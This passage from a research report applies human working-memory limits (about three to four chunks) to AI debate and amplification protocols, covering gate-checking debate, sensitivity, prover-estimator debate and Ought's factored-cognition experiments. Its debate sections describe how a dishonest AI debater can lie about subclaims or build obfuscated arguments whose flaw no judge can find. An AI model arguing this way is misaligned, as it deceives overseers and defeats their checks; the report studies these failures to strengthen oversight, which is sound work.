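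Graeme Halford and other colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data involved. They saw bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, each with an incomplete description, and chose the words that made the description fit the graph. In one example of a two-way interaction, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. A three-way interaction adds a variable that changes the size of this difference, and so on.

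Halford's team chose interactions because people cannot easily solve them in parts. To find out whether a third variable changes the pattern, a person has to consider it together with the other two. To keep the amount of material as constant as possible, the team compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total of eight bars, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. This made it unlikely that people did worse just because they had more to look at.

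Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems. On five-way problems, people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that confidence fell too, and quotes a typical comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Participants could look back at the graph, but this did not remove the limit.

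This result is mixed evidence for a three-chunk judge. People could solve some four-way problems, so a store of three is too strict if each variable takes up one chunk. But they were already struggling at four, even though they were specialists working on their own kind of material, and lay judges would probably do no better. Most arguments are also easier to split into steps than a statistical interaction is, so the limit applies to a single step that can't be split further.

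Halford also warned that people with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A judge who did this would still give a verdict that looked the same as a carefully considered one.

Cowan counts Halford's earlier work among the evidence for a limit of about four, although Cowan's limit is on how many chunks people can hold and Halford's is on how many variables they can relate. Cowan also lists Halford among the researchers who think storage and processing have separate limits.

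### Do skilled readers escape the limit?

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts can get around the short-term limit by using what they called long-term working memory. An expert stores new information in long-term memory almost as it arrives and keeps only a few cues in short-term memory to retrieve it. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson apply the idea to reading, which they treat as a form of expert performance. If they are right, a judge's limit of three or four chunks would matter much less, because each cue could lead back to a large part of the debate.

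Ericsson and Kintsch based their case partly on experiments in which Murray Glanzer and colleagues interrupted readers with arithmetic or unrelated text. The readers could still answer questions about what they had read. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that a reader could stop for more than 30 seconds with no observable loss of comprehension.

Gobet and Simon's objection to the theory comes from chess. Ericsson and Kintsch had suggested that experienced players have a mental structure with a place for each of the 64 squares, which lets them quickly store what they see. Such a structure should work for any arrangement of pieces, including a random one. At a quarter of a second per piece, the time CHREST takes to fill a slot, a player could store 25 pieces in just over six seconds. But according to the curve Gobet and Simon fitted to their results, Masters recall only about 32% of the pieces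 on a random board after ten seconds and 72% after a minute.

That is a good argument against the 64-square structure, but it doesn't carry over to text, because Ericsson and Kintsch don't claim that readers have a ready-made place for every possible sentence. The closest equivalent of a random board would be a page of scrambled words. Poor memory for such a page wouldn't surprise them, since in their theory readers rely on knowledge and meaning. Gobet and Simon's second complaint does apply to text. The theory isn't a working program and doesn't specify how long its processes take, so it makes few exact predictions for prose either.

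Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, noticed that readers in the earlier studies could answer each question from a single line, such as one naming an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter. They tested the effect of interruptions using passages and questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, that required readers to connect information across paragraphs. In the first experiment, 24 students read four passages of four paragraphs each. In two of the passages, students did 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs. They answered an average of 10.8 of 16 questions correctly without interruptions and 9.04 with them, and no student did better when interrupted.

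A second experiment tested both comprehension and recognition of individual statements. Interruptions lowered comprehension scores from 5.42 to 4.38 but left recognition scores almost unchanged, at about 6.5. In a third experiment, showing a blank screen for 15 seconds before each interruption removed the harm. Foroughi and colleagues take this to mean that readers need short-term memory for longer to connect information than to recognise it. CHREST could explain this similarly, since 15 seconds is enough to learn one new chunk, but nobody appears to have simulated it.

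Delaney and Ericsson (2016) replied that the readers had stored the text in long-term memory, but the interruptions made it harder to retrieve, so readers had to restore access before they could continue without loss. This is plausible and saves the theory, but it weakens the original test. Ericsson and Kintsch had recommended interruptions as a way to tell the two kinds of memory apart. If interruptions can also make information in long-term memory hard to retrieve, a drop in comprehension no longer shows which kind the reader was using.

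The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that readers can retrieve earlier statements, but much weaker grounds for thinking that they can relate many at once. It also links this skill to knowledge of the subject. Hambrick (1998), summarising Ericsson and Kintsch's article, says that readers most need access to what they have already read when the material is technical and full of jargon. A debate judge may read fluently but know little about the subject, which is often why someone set up the debate.

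### Memory limits in ACT-R and Soar

A modeller who doubts that people have a fixed store could use an architecture without one. In *Dispelling the magic*, a reply to Cowan, Taatgen objects that a capacity of four describes the data but doesn't explain them. He also asks how a person's capacity could average 3.5 if the store has a whole number of places, and how a child's capacity could grow except in sudden jumps.

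ACT-R, as he describes it, attends to one item at a time and keeps everything else in long-term memory. Each memory has a level of activation that fades with time, and other memories interfere with it. His model of memory for lists of digits reproduced Miller's limit of seven items, plus or minus two, when it could rehearse. Without rehearsal, its performance dropped sharply at around four items, although the program didn't specify that number. He also simulated people with better and worse memories by changing one parameter, which controls how activation spreads.

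The sudden drop occurs because the chance of recalling a whole list is the product of the chances of recalling each item. If a person has a 90% chance of recalling each item in a list of four, the chance of getting the whole list right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a list of six causes enough interference to lower the chance per item to 80%, the chance for the whole list is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A gradual decline in recall of each item can therefore look like a store that has filled up. This also weakens the argument from Luck and Vogel's squares, since a steep fall after three or four items need not mean that memory has three or four places.

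Soar's working memory is unlimited, so a Soar judge would forget only if the modeller made it forget, for example by letting unused items decay or writing rules that discard them. This freedom is a disadvantage for testing debate, because the result could depend on rules with no basis in psychology.

The architectures would also fail differently on the same transcript. Suppose a judge has to combine a premise from the first page with three from the last. In CHREST, the early premise has left the short-term store unless it belongs to the largest chunk found so far or the judge has had time to learn it. In ACT-R, the judge has some chance of retrieving it, and that chance rises with rereading and falls if the debaters have since said similar things. A Soar judge without added limits would have all four premises available and could fail only if it lacked knowledge or had a bad rule. ACT-R probably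 comes closest to how people forget text, while CHREST is easier to analyse because its limit is a single number.

### Values a modeller could defend

A capacity of three to five chunks is defensible for an average adult reading unfamiliar arguments, and four is a better default than three. Three makes sense for a cautious simulation or for checks where every premise bears on every other, because Halford's participants were already less accurate with four variables. To represent a varied group of judges, a modeller could draw capacities from two to six, the range Cowan gives for individuals. A capacity of seven would suit only a short list, such as the names of witnesses, that the judge can rehearse and doesn't have to reason about. For a judge who knows the subject, the modeller should make the chunks larger but keep the same number of them.

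## What can a judge who holds three chunks at once check in a debate?

Whether three or four chunks are enough to judge a debate depends on how many the judge needs at once. The simultaneous load of a check is the number of chunks a person must hold at once to make it. This measure is new to this report, and the published theory of debate uses other measures. Adding up a receipt with 200 items takes 200 additions, but each addition needs only the running total and the next price, so the load is two. A four-line riddle can have a higher load if no line makes sense without the other three.

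More time or more judges can help when there is more to read or more to check. They help much less when a single check requires a judge to hold too much in mind at once, as in Halford's five-way graph problems.

### One gate in a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge has to read. Its "debate query complexity" is the smallest total number of bits the judge must read from the question and transcript to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the debaters may write as much as they like.

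Their central example is a circuit, a network of gates that computes the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The last gate's output is the answer. Everyone in the debate knows the wiring.

1. Alice, who argues that the answer is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
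2. Bob, who argues that the answer is 1, accepts her values or names one gate. He can name a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the last gate if Alice wrote 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the value breaks the gate's rule, or if it is the last gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

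Suppose the true answer is 0. Alice can write the true values, and then every gate's value follows its rule and the last value is 0. She passes the check whichever gate Bob names.

Now suppose the true answer is 1. If Alice writes 1 at the last gate, Bob points to it and wins. If she writes 0 there, at least one gate must break its rule, and Bob wins by naming such a gate. If every gate followed its rule, the gates that take their inputs straight from the question would have the right values, because the judge can look those inputs up. The gates that depend on them would then be right too, and so on up to the last gate, which would have to be 1.

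In a circuit with s gates, Bob needs log2(s) bits to name one gate. The judge reads those bits, plus one for the gate's value and two for the values of its inputs, for a total of log2(s) + 3. That is 23 bits for a circuit of 2^20 gates (a little over a million) and 43 bits for one of 2^40 gates (about a trillion). The judge has to hold the same amount in mind at once in both cases, because the judge compares three values using one rule.

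This assumes some external memory. A judge who had to find the gate by hand would need to remember a string of 20 ones and zeros, far more than people can hold without rehearsing or grouping them. A screen could instead show the gate and its inputs in response to Bob's choice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge cannot read much less than this. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the values of the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^10 different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 reads. Choosing at random saves at most three reads if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time. So harder questions need slightly more reading, but not necessarily a higher load.

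### Does the rule take a fourth place?

Three values fill a store that holds three chunks. If the rule also takes up a place, CHREST with Gobet and Simon's setting cannot check even one gate, but a judge with four places can.

A gate with two inputs relates three variables, the two inputs and the output. Halford's way of counting suggests that the gate's rule doesn't add a fourth, because the rule is the relation between those three. But the judge also has to notice whether the gate is an AND or an OR, and since that changes from gate to gate, it could count as a fourth variable.

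Circuit designers can avoid this because any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Replacing an AND takes two NANDs and replacing an OR takes three, so the circuit at most triples in size. For the circuit of 2^20 gates, the judge would then read at most 25 bits instead of 23 but would apply the same rule every time, which should be a worthwhile trade for someone short of memory.

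Practice also helps. The two inputs and the output of a NAND gate can form only eight patterns, four correct and four incorrect. At eight seconds each, CHREST could learn all eight in about a minute, or somewhat longer if it built them up piece by piece. It would then recognise each gate as a single familiar pattern, either right or wrong, with a load of one.

The rule therefore takes up a place in memory only until the judge has practised it enough. Arguments in ordinary language seldom use the same rule a thousand times in a row, so it is safer to count the rule and assume a load of four.

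### A judge who cannot look back

Debate query complexity counts the bits a judge reads but doesn't limit how much the judge remembers. An older branch of theory limits memory directly. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) considers a judge whose memory stays the same size however long the question is. The judge can reread the question but reads the debate only once, from beginning to end.

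Without randomness, this judge can settle only very simple questions, such as whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It cannot tell whether a long string of brackets balances. With a few secret coin tosses, it can settle any problem in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time.

The judge gains this power from spot checks. Suppose the debaters are working through a computation that requires tracking six positions in the question at once, but the judge can track only one. The judge picks a position by tossing coins, keeps the choice secret and relies on Alice to report what is at the other five. If Alice is defending a wrong answer, she has to misreport at least one position, and the judge has roughly a one in six chance of watching that position. The debate then starts again with a new secret choice.

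In the original version, an undetected lie could keep the debate from ever ending. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) fixes this by letting Bob concede a round so that the next one can begin. By Gezer's formula, a debate with six positions needs 35 rounds to reduce the risk of error to 5%.

This is the closest that theory comes to a judge with a fixed number of chunks, but it is only a loose match. The judge's memory is fixed in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the question, though it still depends on the problem and on how small the error must be. The judge also has to remember both the state of the computation and the position it is following. For a given problem, that could be far more than a person can hold.

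### Ninety-nine papers

Most human questions are about evidence rather than gates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, Alice, who has written a social science paper and says one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the sound published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them are sound and support it.

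Bob can check one of her 66 papers at random, without knowing which ones she is lying about. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. His chance of picking one of those is at least 17 in 66, slightly more than a quarter.

If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false paper would overturn the majority, and checking one paper at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if she is right.

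They measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, such that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, any such set includes at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues use exact fractions instead of whole papers and get 4.) With 50 supporting papers out of 99, ρ is 50. If an argument needs all of its 99 premises to be true, ρ is 99.

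Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the weights add up to ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

A subclaim such as "paper 31 is sound and supports the assumption" may still be too much for the judge. Alice then splits it again, Bob picks again, and they continue for d levels until they reach a claim that the judge can decide directly. The chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρ^d. The table applies this formula with ρ = 4 at every level. The numbers of runs and the times were calculated for this report, and the times assume that the judge spends five minutes on each final claim.

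| Levels of splitting | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 55 minutes |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 3.9 hours |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 15.9 hours |
| 4 | 1/256 | 766 | 64 hours |

With three levels and 99 subclaims per split, the whole tree has 970,299 final claims, so 191 checks is far fewer than checking them all. The judge sees one final claim at a time and need not remember the others, so the judge stays within the memory limit as long as each final claim is small enough.

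Time is now the constraint, although several people could share the runs. A judge who had to learn only three new chunks per claim, at eight seconds each, would spend 76 minutes on learning alone. A judge with a smaller memory can handle only smaller claims, so Alice has to split them further, and each extra level multiplies the number of runs by about four.

A more sophisticated protocol would not help much. Li and colleagues prove that if the human can only answer yes or no to each final claim, any method needs a number of answers proportional to ρ^d. By their formula, with three levels and ρ = 4, a method needs at least 58 answers to be right 95% of the time.

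### Flaws that neither debater can find

The gate protocol relies on Bob to find the bad gate, and the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many of them on physics questions, and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

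Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two primes so large that nobody can work out what they are. A quick test can still show that x is not prime, but Alice says that it is. She divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob cannot say which without factoring x. The judge needs to hold very little in mind at once to follow Alice's argument, and almost any step the judge chose to check would be correct.

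In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that subclaim, then does the same again. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several useful false premises.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew out two as trees, and less than half of each tree already had about 30 steps. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If 30 steps all have to be true and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being true. At 96% per step, that falls to 29%.

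A low memory limit adds to the difficulty because the argument must be split into smaller steps, and so into more of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of data, and that an argument for the same answer using only steps a human can check could be too long for the AI to write out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) responds by moving the burden of finding errors from Bob to Alice. Alice, the prover, still splits the problem into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that the human judge can decide, and the judge's verdict is compared with Bob's last estimate.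 In every round, Alice earns points only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

However, some correct arguments lose. Alice can be sure of winning only with arguments that survive small errors in their parts. This condition is called stability and is equivalent to a low ρ. (The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, and three of its authors corrected the main theorem in 2026.) A long mathematical proof isn't stable, because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematics, with debate used for less formal kinds of evidence.

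Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol guarantees it for each question. Prover-estimator debate is also practical only when it splits a claim into a few subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so splitting a claim into 99 papers is infeasible. In both protocols, however, the judge checks one final claim at a time.

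### Final claims that will not split

These results limit how many final claims the judge sees, but most of them don't limit how complicated each claim is. In the doubly-efficient protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, but each judgement can be about a text of any length.

One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The judge might have to say whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. That could depend on how the researchers assigned students to groups, how many dropped out, whether the students knew what they were drinking and how much the groups' exam scores differed. Whether a given dropout rate invalidates a study can depend on the rest of its design. If the judge has to weigh four such facts together, the load is at least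 four, not counting the standard the judge applies, and Halford's participants already struggled at four.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a circuit can represent the judge's own reasoning, Alice can write out the value of every gate and Bob can point to a mistake. In theory, the judge would then check one gate instead of weighing four facts. But this requires someone to know the circuit, and nobody has one for a person's overall impression of a study. A debater who supplied one would in effect be telling the judge how to think. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are hidden from the debaters as an open problem.

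A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. To allow for disagreement between people, in the 2023 paper Alice states the probability that a person would give a certain answer, and the judge tests her figure by asking people repeatedly. With the paper's printed constants, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million judgements, even if errors in individual steps do not build up. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version would surely accept a rougher estimate, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the number is small.

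### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a source whose answers are correct by definition, but an overloaded judge makes mistakes. Suppose Alice is honest in the example with 191 runs. With a perfect judge, she wins every run. If the judge gets 1% of final claims wrong at random, she has an 85% chance of losing at least one run, so anyone who treats a single loss as proof of a lie will usually conclude, wrongly, that she lied.

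Counting her losses works better. She would lose about 1.9 runs on average if she were honest, and at least 4.8 if her main claim were false. The loss counts in the two cases can overlap, so telling them apart reliably would take more runs and more of the judge's time. Repetition helps only with random mistakes, not with biased verdicts.

In training, one wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn what the judge will accept from its verdicts alone, without seeing the correct answers. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning of this kind, the number of mistakes need not be much greater than k when k is large. With debate, it can grow in proportion to k times d.

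Lechner and colleagues prove this for problems designed to be hard, with debaters that cooperate instead of competing, so the result describes the worst case rather than the typical one. It is still a reason to worry about a judge who is right 99% of the time.

### How much fits in a chunk?

A more basic objection to the approach is that a chunk can hold any amount of familiar material. A number theorist might take in "x fails the Miller–Rabin test, so x is not prime" as one chunk, while other people would first need to learn what the test is and why it works.

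Barnes and Christiano describe the same gap from the debater's side. An expert's concepts allow a much shorter argument than any a layperson could follow. The expert may trust those concepts because of long experience, which no chain of simple steps can fully replace.

In the extreme case, a judge who had memorised the correct verdict for every possible transcript could judge any debate with a load of one chunk. A three-chunk limit therefore does not rule out any debate unless we also specify what the judge already knows.

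CHREST's learning time restores some limit. If a step combines k yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no conclusion, the facts and the conclusion can form 2^(k+1) patterns. The table shows how long it would take to learn them all by rote at eight seconds each, without a break.

| Facts combined in one step | Patterns to learn | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | About 1 minute |
| 5 | 64 | 8.5 minutes |
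| 10 | 2,048 | 4.6 hours |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 194 days |

People often do better than this by learning a general rule, such as "all ten must be true". CHREST mostly learns patterns, so the table is a better guide to the program than to a person. The table suggests that practice can turn a small step into a single chunk, but not an arbitrary large one.

In a half-hour debate, CHREST could learn at most 225 new chunks, and only if it did nothing else. A simulated judge would therefore have to start with most of its chunks, so a researcher needs to fix them before the debate, along with the capacity and the time allowed. Otherwise, the researcher could keep the limit at three and still get almost any result by choosing bigger chunks.

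## What can a worker who holds three chunks at once add to amplification?

A debate judge can ignore almost everything the debaters agree on. In amplification, someone has to split the question and combine all the answers, so a small memory affects the whole task, not just a final check.

### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Their procedure has four parts, which run at the same time:

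1. H receives a question and thinks of a useful subquestion, which X answers. They repeat this a fixed number of times, then H answers the original question. The program records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place on many more questions, with X still answering the subquestions. This produces a large set of questions paired with answers.
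4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

As X improves, the answers it learns from also improve. Nobody works through the whole tree of subquestions, because X stands in for all the layers below the first.

One of the toy tasks shows roughly how much H has to hold. X has access to a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links, and H has to find the distance from x to y. H first checks for a direct link. If there isn't one, H asks X for the first point on the way, z, and checks that x links to z. H then asks for the distance from z to y and adds one. This takes at most three places in memory. Finding the first point is harder, because H may have to choose between two candidates by comparing their distances, which means holding two points and two distances at once. The hand-written program that played H could do this, but a person with three places would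 need to write something down.

### Factored cognition

Amplification is useful outside toy tasks only if people can split real questions in a similar way. Starting in 2018, the non-profit research lab Ought tested this idea on people and called it factored cognition. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes it as solving complex mental tasks by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained parts. A part is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing the whole task. For example, someone working on part of a physics problem need not know that it is about physics.

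This is more demanding than ordinary teamwork. An engineer designing a battery for an electric car knows it is for a car and can notice if the instructions make no sense for one.

### How a small memory changes the tree

Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 facts, and a worker can combine three of them into a summary that fits in one chunk. Each step replaces three items with one, so it takes 500 steps to reach a single answer. The steps form seven layers, because six layers could cover only 3⁶ = 729 facts.

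The worker also has to remember the question. In CHREST, three new facts would push the question out of the short-term store unless it was the largest chunk there. If the question always takes up one of the three places, the worker can combine only two facts at a time. The table shows the effect if each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong and nobody corrects mistakes. These figures are calculated from those assumptions and are not experimental results.

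| Facts combined per step | Steps | Layers | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 999 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 500 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 333 | 5 | 3.5% |

A worker with four places, one of them taken up by the question, falls in the middle row.

A long proof needs a flawless run, but many other questions can tolerate some mistakes. If the worker is counting how many of 1,000 studies support a claim, one mistake rarely changes which side has the majority. Each fact also passes through only seven steps on its way to the top, so it has a 93% chance of reaching it without a mistake, or 90% with ten layers.

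Smaller steps may also be easier. Combining two facts at a time takes twice as many steps as combining three, so it leads to fewer errors overall if it more than halves the error rate per step. That could happen for someone working close to their limit, since the specialists in Halford's graph experiment became significantly less accurate when they had to relate four variables instead of three.

During training, X learns from many examples, so it will probably learn the right answers if H′ is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are random. If H′ always makes the same mistake on the same kind of question, X will learn that mistake. In the toy tasks, however, Christiano and colleagues found that combined answers at each depth were slightly less accurate than X's own answers one level down, because H needs several correct answers at once.

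### What voting costs

Asking several workers to do the same step removes most random mistakes cheaply. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep collecting votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independent and correct with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability

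1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 99% and an answer needs a lead of two votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 9,800 steps. A 500-step tree is then flawless 95% of the time and uses an average of just over two votes per step. The next table uses their formulas to estimate roughly how many votes each tree needs to be flawless at least 90% of the time.

| Accuracy of one vote | Votes when combining three facts at a time | Votes when combining two |
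|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,020 | 2,040 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| 75% | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| 60% | 52,500 | 115,000 |

At a minute per vote, the case with the fewest votes takes 17 hours and the case with the most takes about 1,900 hours, almost a year of full-time work, though many people could share it.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model chose one move and saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system made every move correctly. It also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same steps.

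This is strong evidence that workers who each see very little can complete a very large task. But the researchers put the strategy in the prompt, so the system never had to work out how to divide the problem. The puzzle also has one correct next move, which makes votes easy to count. Votes on summaries would be harder to count, because two people's summaries of the same three facts will seldom match word for word, and someone would have to decide whether they agree.

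The formula also assumes that voters make mistakes independently. A calculation in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N voters are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between voters in getting a question right. If r is 0.2, 100 voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above five.

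Language models can share so many errors that a majority vote does worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote on one set of questions scored 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges recovered only 0.2 of those points.

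Memory limits are likely to produce shared mistakes, since a step that needs five chunks will overload nearly everyone who can hold three. If overload reduces accuracy on a two-way choice to 40%, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the right answer's chance of winning to about 16%. More votes can't fix such a step, so someone has to reduce the number of chunks it needs.

Cross-checking can catch some mistakes that voting misses. In the network task, H looks up whether x links to the point X suggested, and returns a question mark if it doesn't. One lookup exposes the error even if every copy of X would have made it. But cross-checking works only when checking an answer is easier than finding it, and the worker has to hold both the answer and what they are comparing it with.

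### People working in relays

Ought's early experiments limited workers' time. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people met online for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer SAT reading questions (Ought, 2018). In most sessions, each person had 90 seconds to answer a small question or split it further. Questions that would take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The organisers decided that the rush made the task needlessly hard and that they should instead limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

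In a separate experiment, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and a working program. Each person had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. Together they started 40 problems and solved four.

That sounds worse than it is. The programmers spent 48 hours altogether, or 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Many of the relays probably ran out of people. That explains the longest relay's failure less well, since it had 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of a one-line bug that was still there at the end, since nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it.

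One player, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's write-up, recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. They made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the notes helped when they removed the need to understand the whole problem, but were a burden when they only recorded what everyone had tried.

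Neither experiment tests a limit of three chunks. By CHREST's figures, a person could learn up to 11 new chunks in 90 seconds and 75 in ten minutes. The experiments show what happens when people have little time to learn the context, which is a related but different problem.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from having people split up the work of finding an answer to having them split up the work of judging one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) mainly attributes the change to checking an answer often being easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku, and to the extremely large trees that splitting up the search had required.

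In the new set-up, a judge had to decide which of two experts was describing a music review honestly. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

Ought could not show that this worked reliably, and the trees were still too large. One tree was unfinished after two months, when 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. Ought's solution was to have the two experts follow a single branch and concede the rest, which made the exercise much more like debate.

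Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a simpler test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine the argument. Other participants each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. At least four people judged each step, and the analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

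| What participants saw | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 | 0 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 | 2 |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 10 | 1 |

The researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a claim after seeing the results, which inflates the results in all three rows. With other cut-offs, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 59% or 55%. Amplification depends on extra layers helping, but splitting an argument into subclaims was not clearly better than showing the quotations directly. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step, so every step in a larger tree would need many votes.

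Many steps were still too complicated. With an intermediate cut-off, nine false claims passed, and a complex step contributed to eight of these errors. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It rested on four subclaims: the reviewer stressed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice that no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics.

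To notice this, a judge had to compare the claim with all four subclaims, which meant holding up to five chunks at once. A worker could check the subclaims one at a time, but only if someone had first thought to ask whether each one mentioned both the excitement and the politics.

Ought finished this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, originally a tool for forecasters. The experiments show that we can't assume competent people will put small pieces of a problem together well, but they were too small and exploratory to show that factored cognition fails.

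### Questions that resist division

Dividing a task into parts can leave out the question that matters most. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports that giving people parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) attributes the failure to an AI dividing the task badly. In one case, the AI asked people about sources and alternative motives, but never whether the assistant in the conversation was being deceptive. The suggested remedy is to tell the AI to ask about the assistant's behaviour. This might work, but someone first has to recognise what kind of task it is.

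Other questions depend on evidence spread across a whole text. Ought gives the example of a reviewer who never calls a film avant-garde but spends two paragraphs describing scenes that make it so. No short quotation from the review conveys that the film is avant-garde. Ought expected larger trees to help but did not test them.

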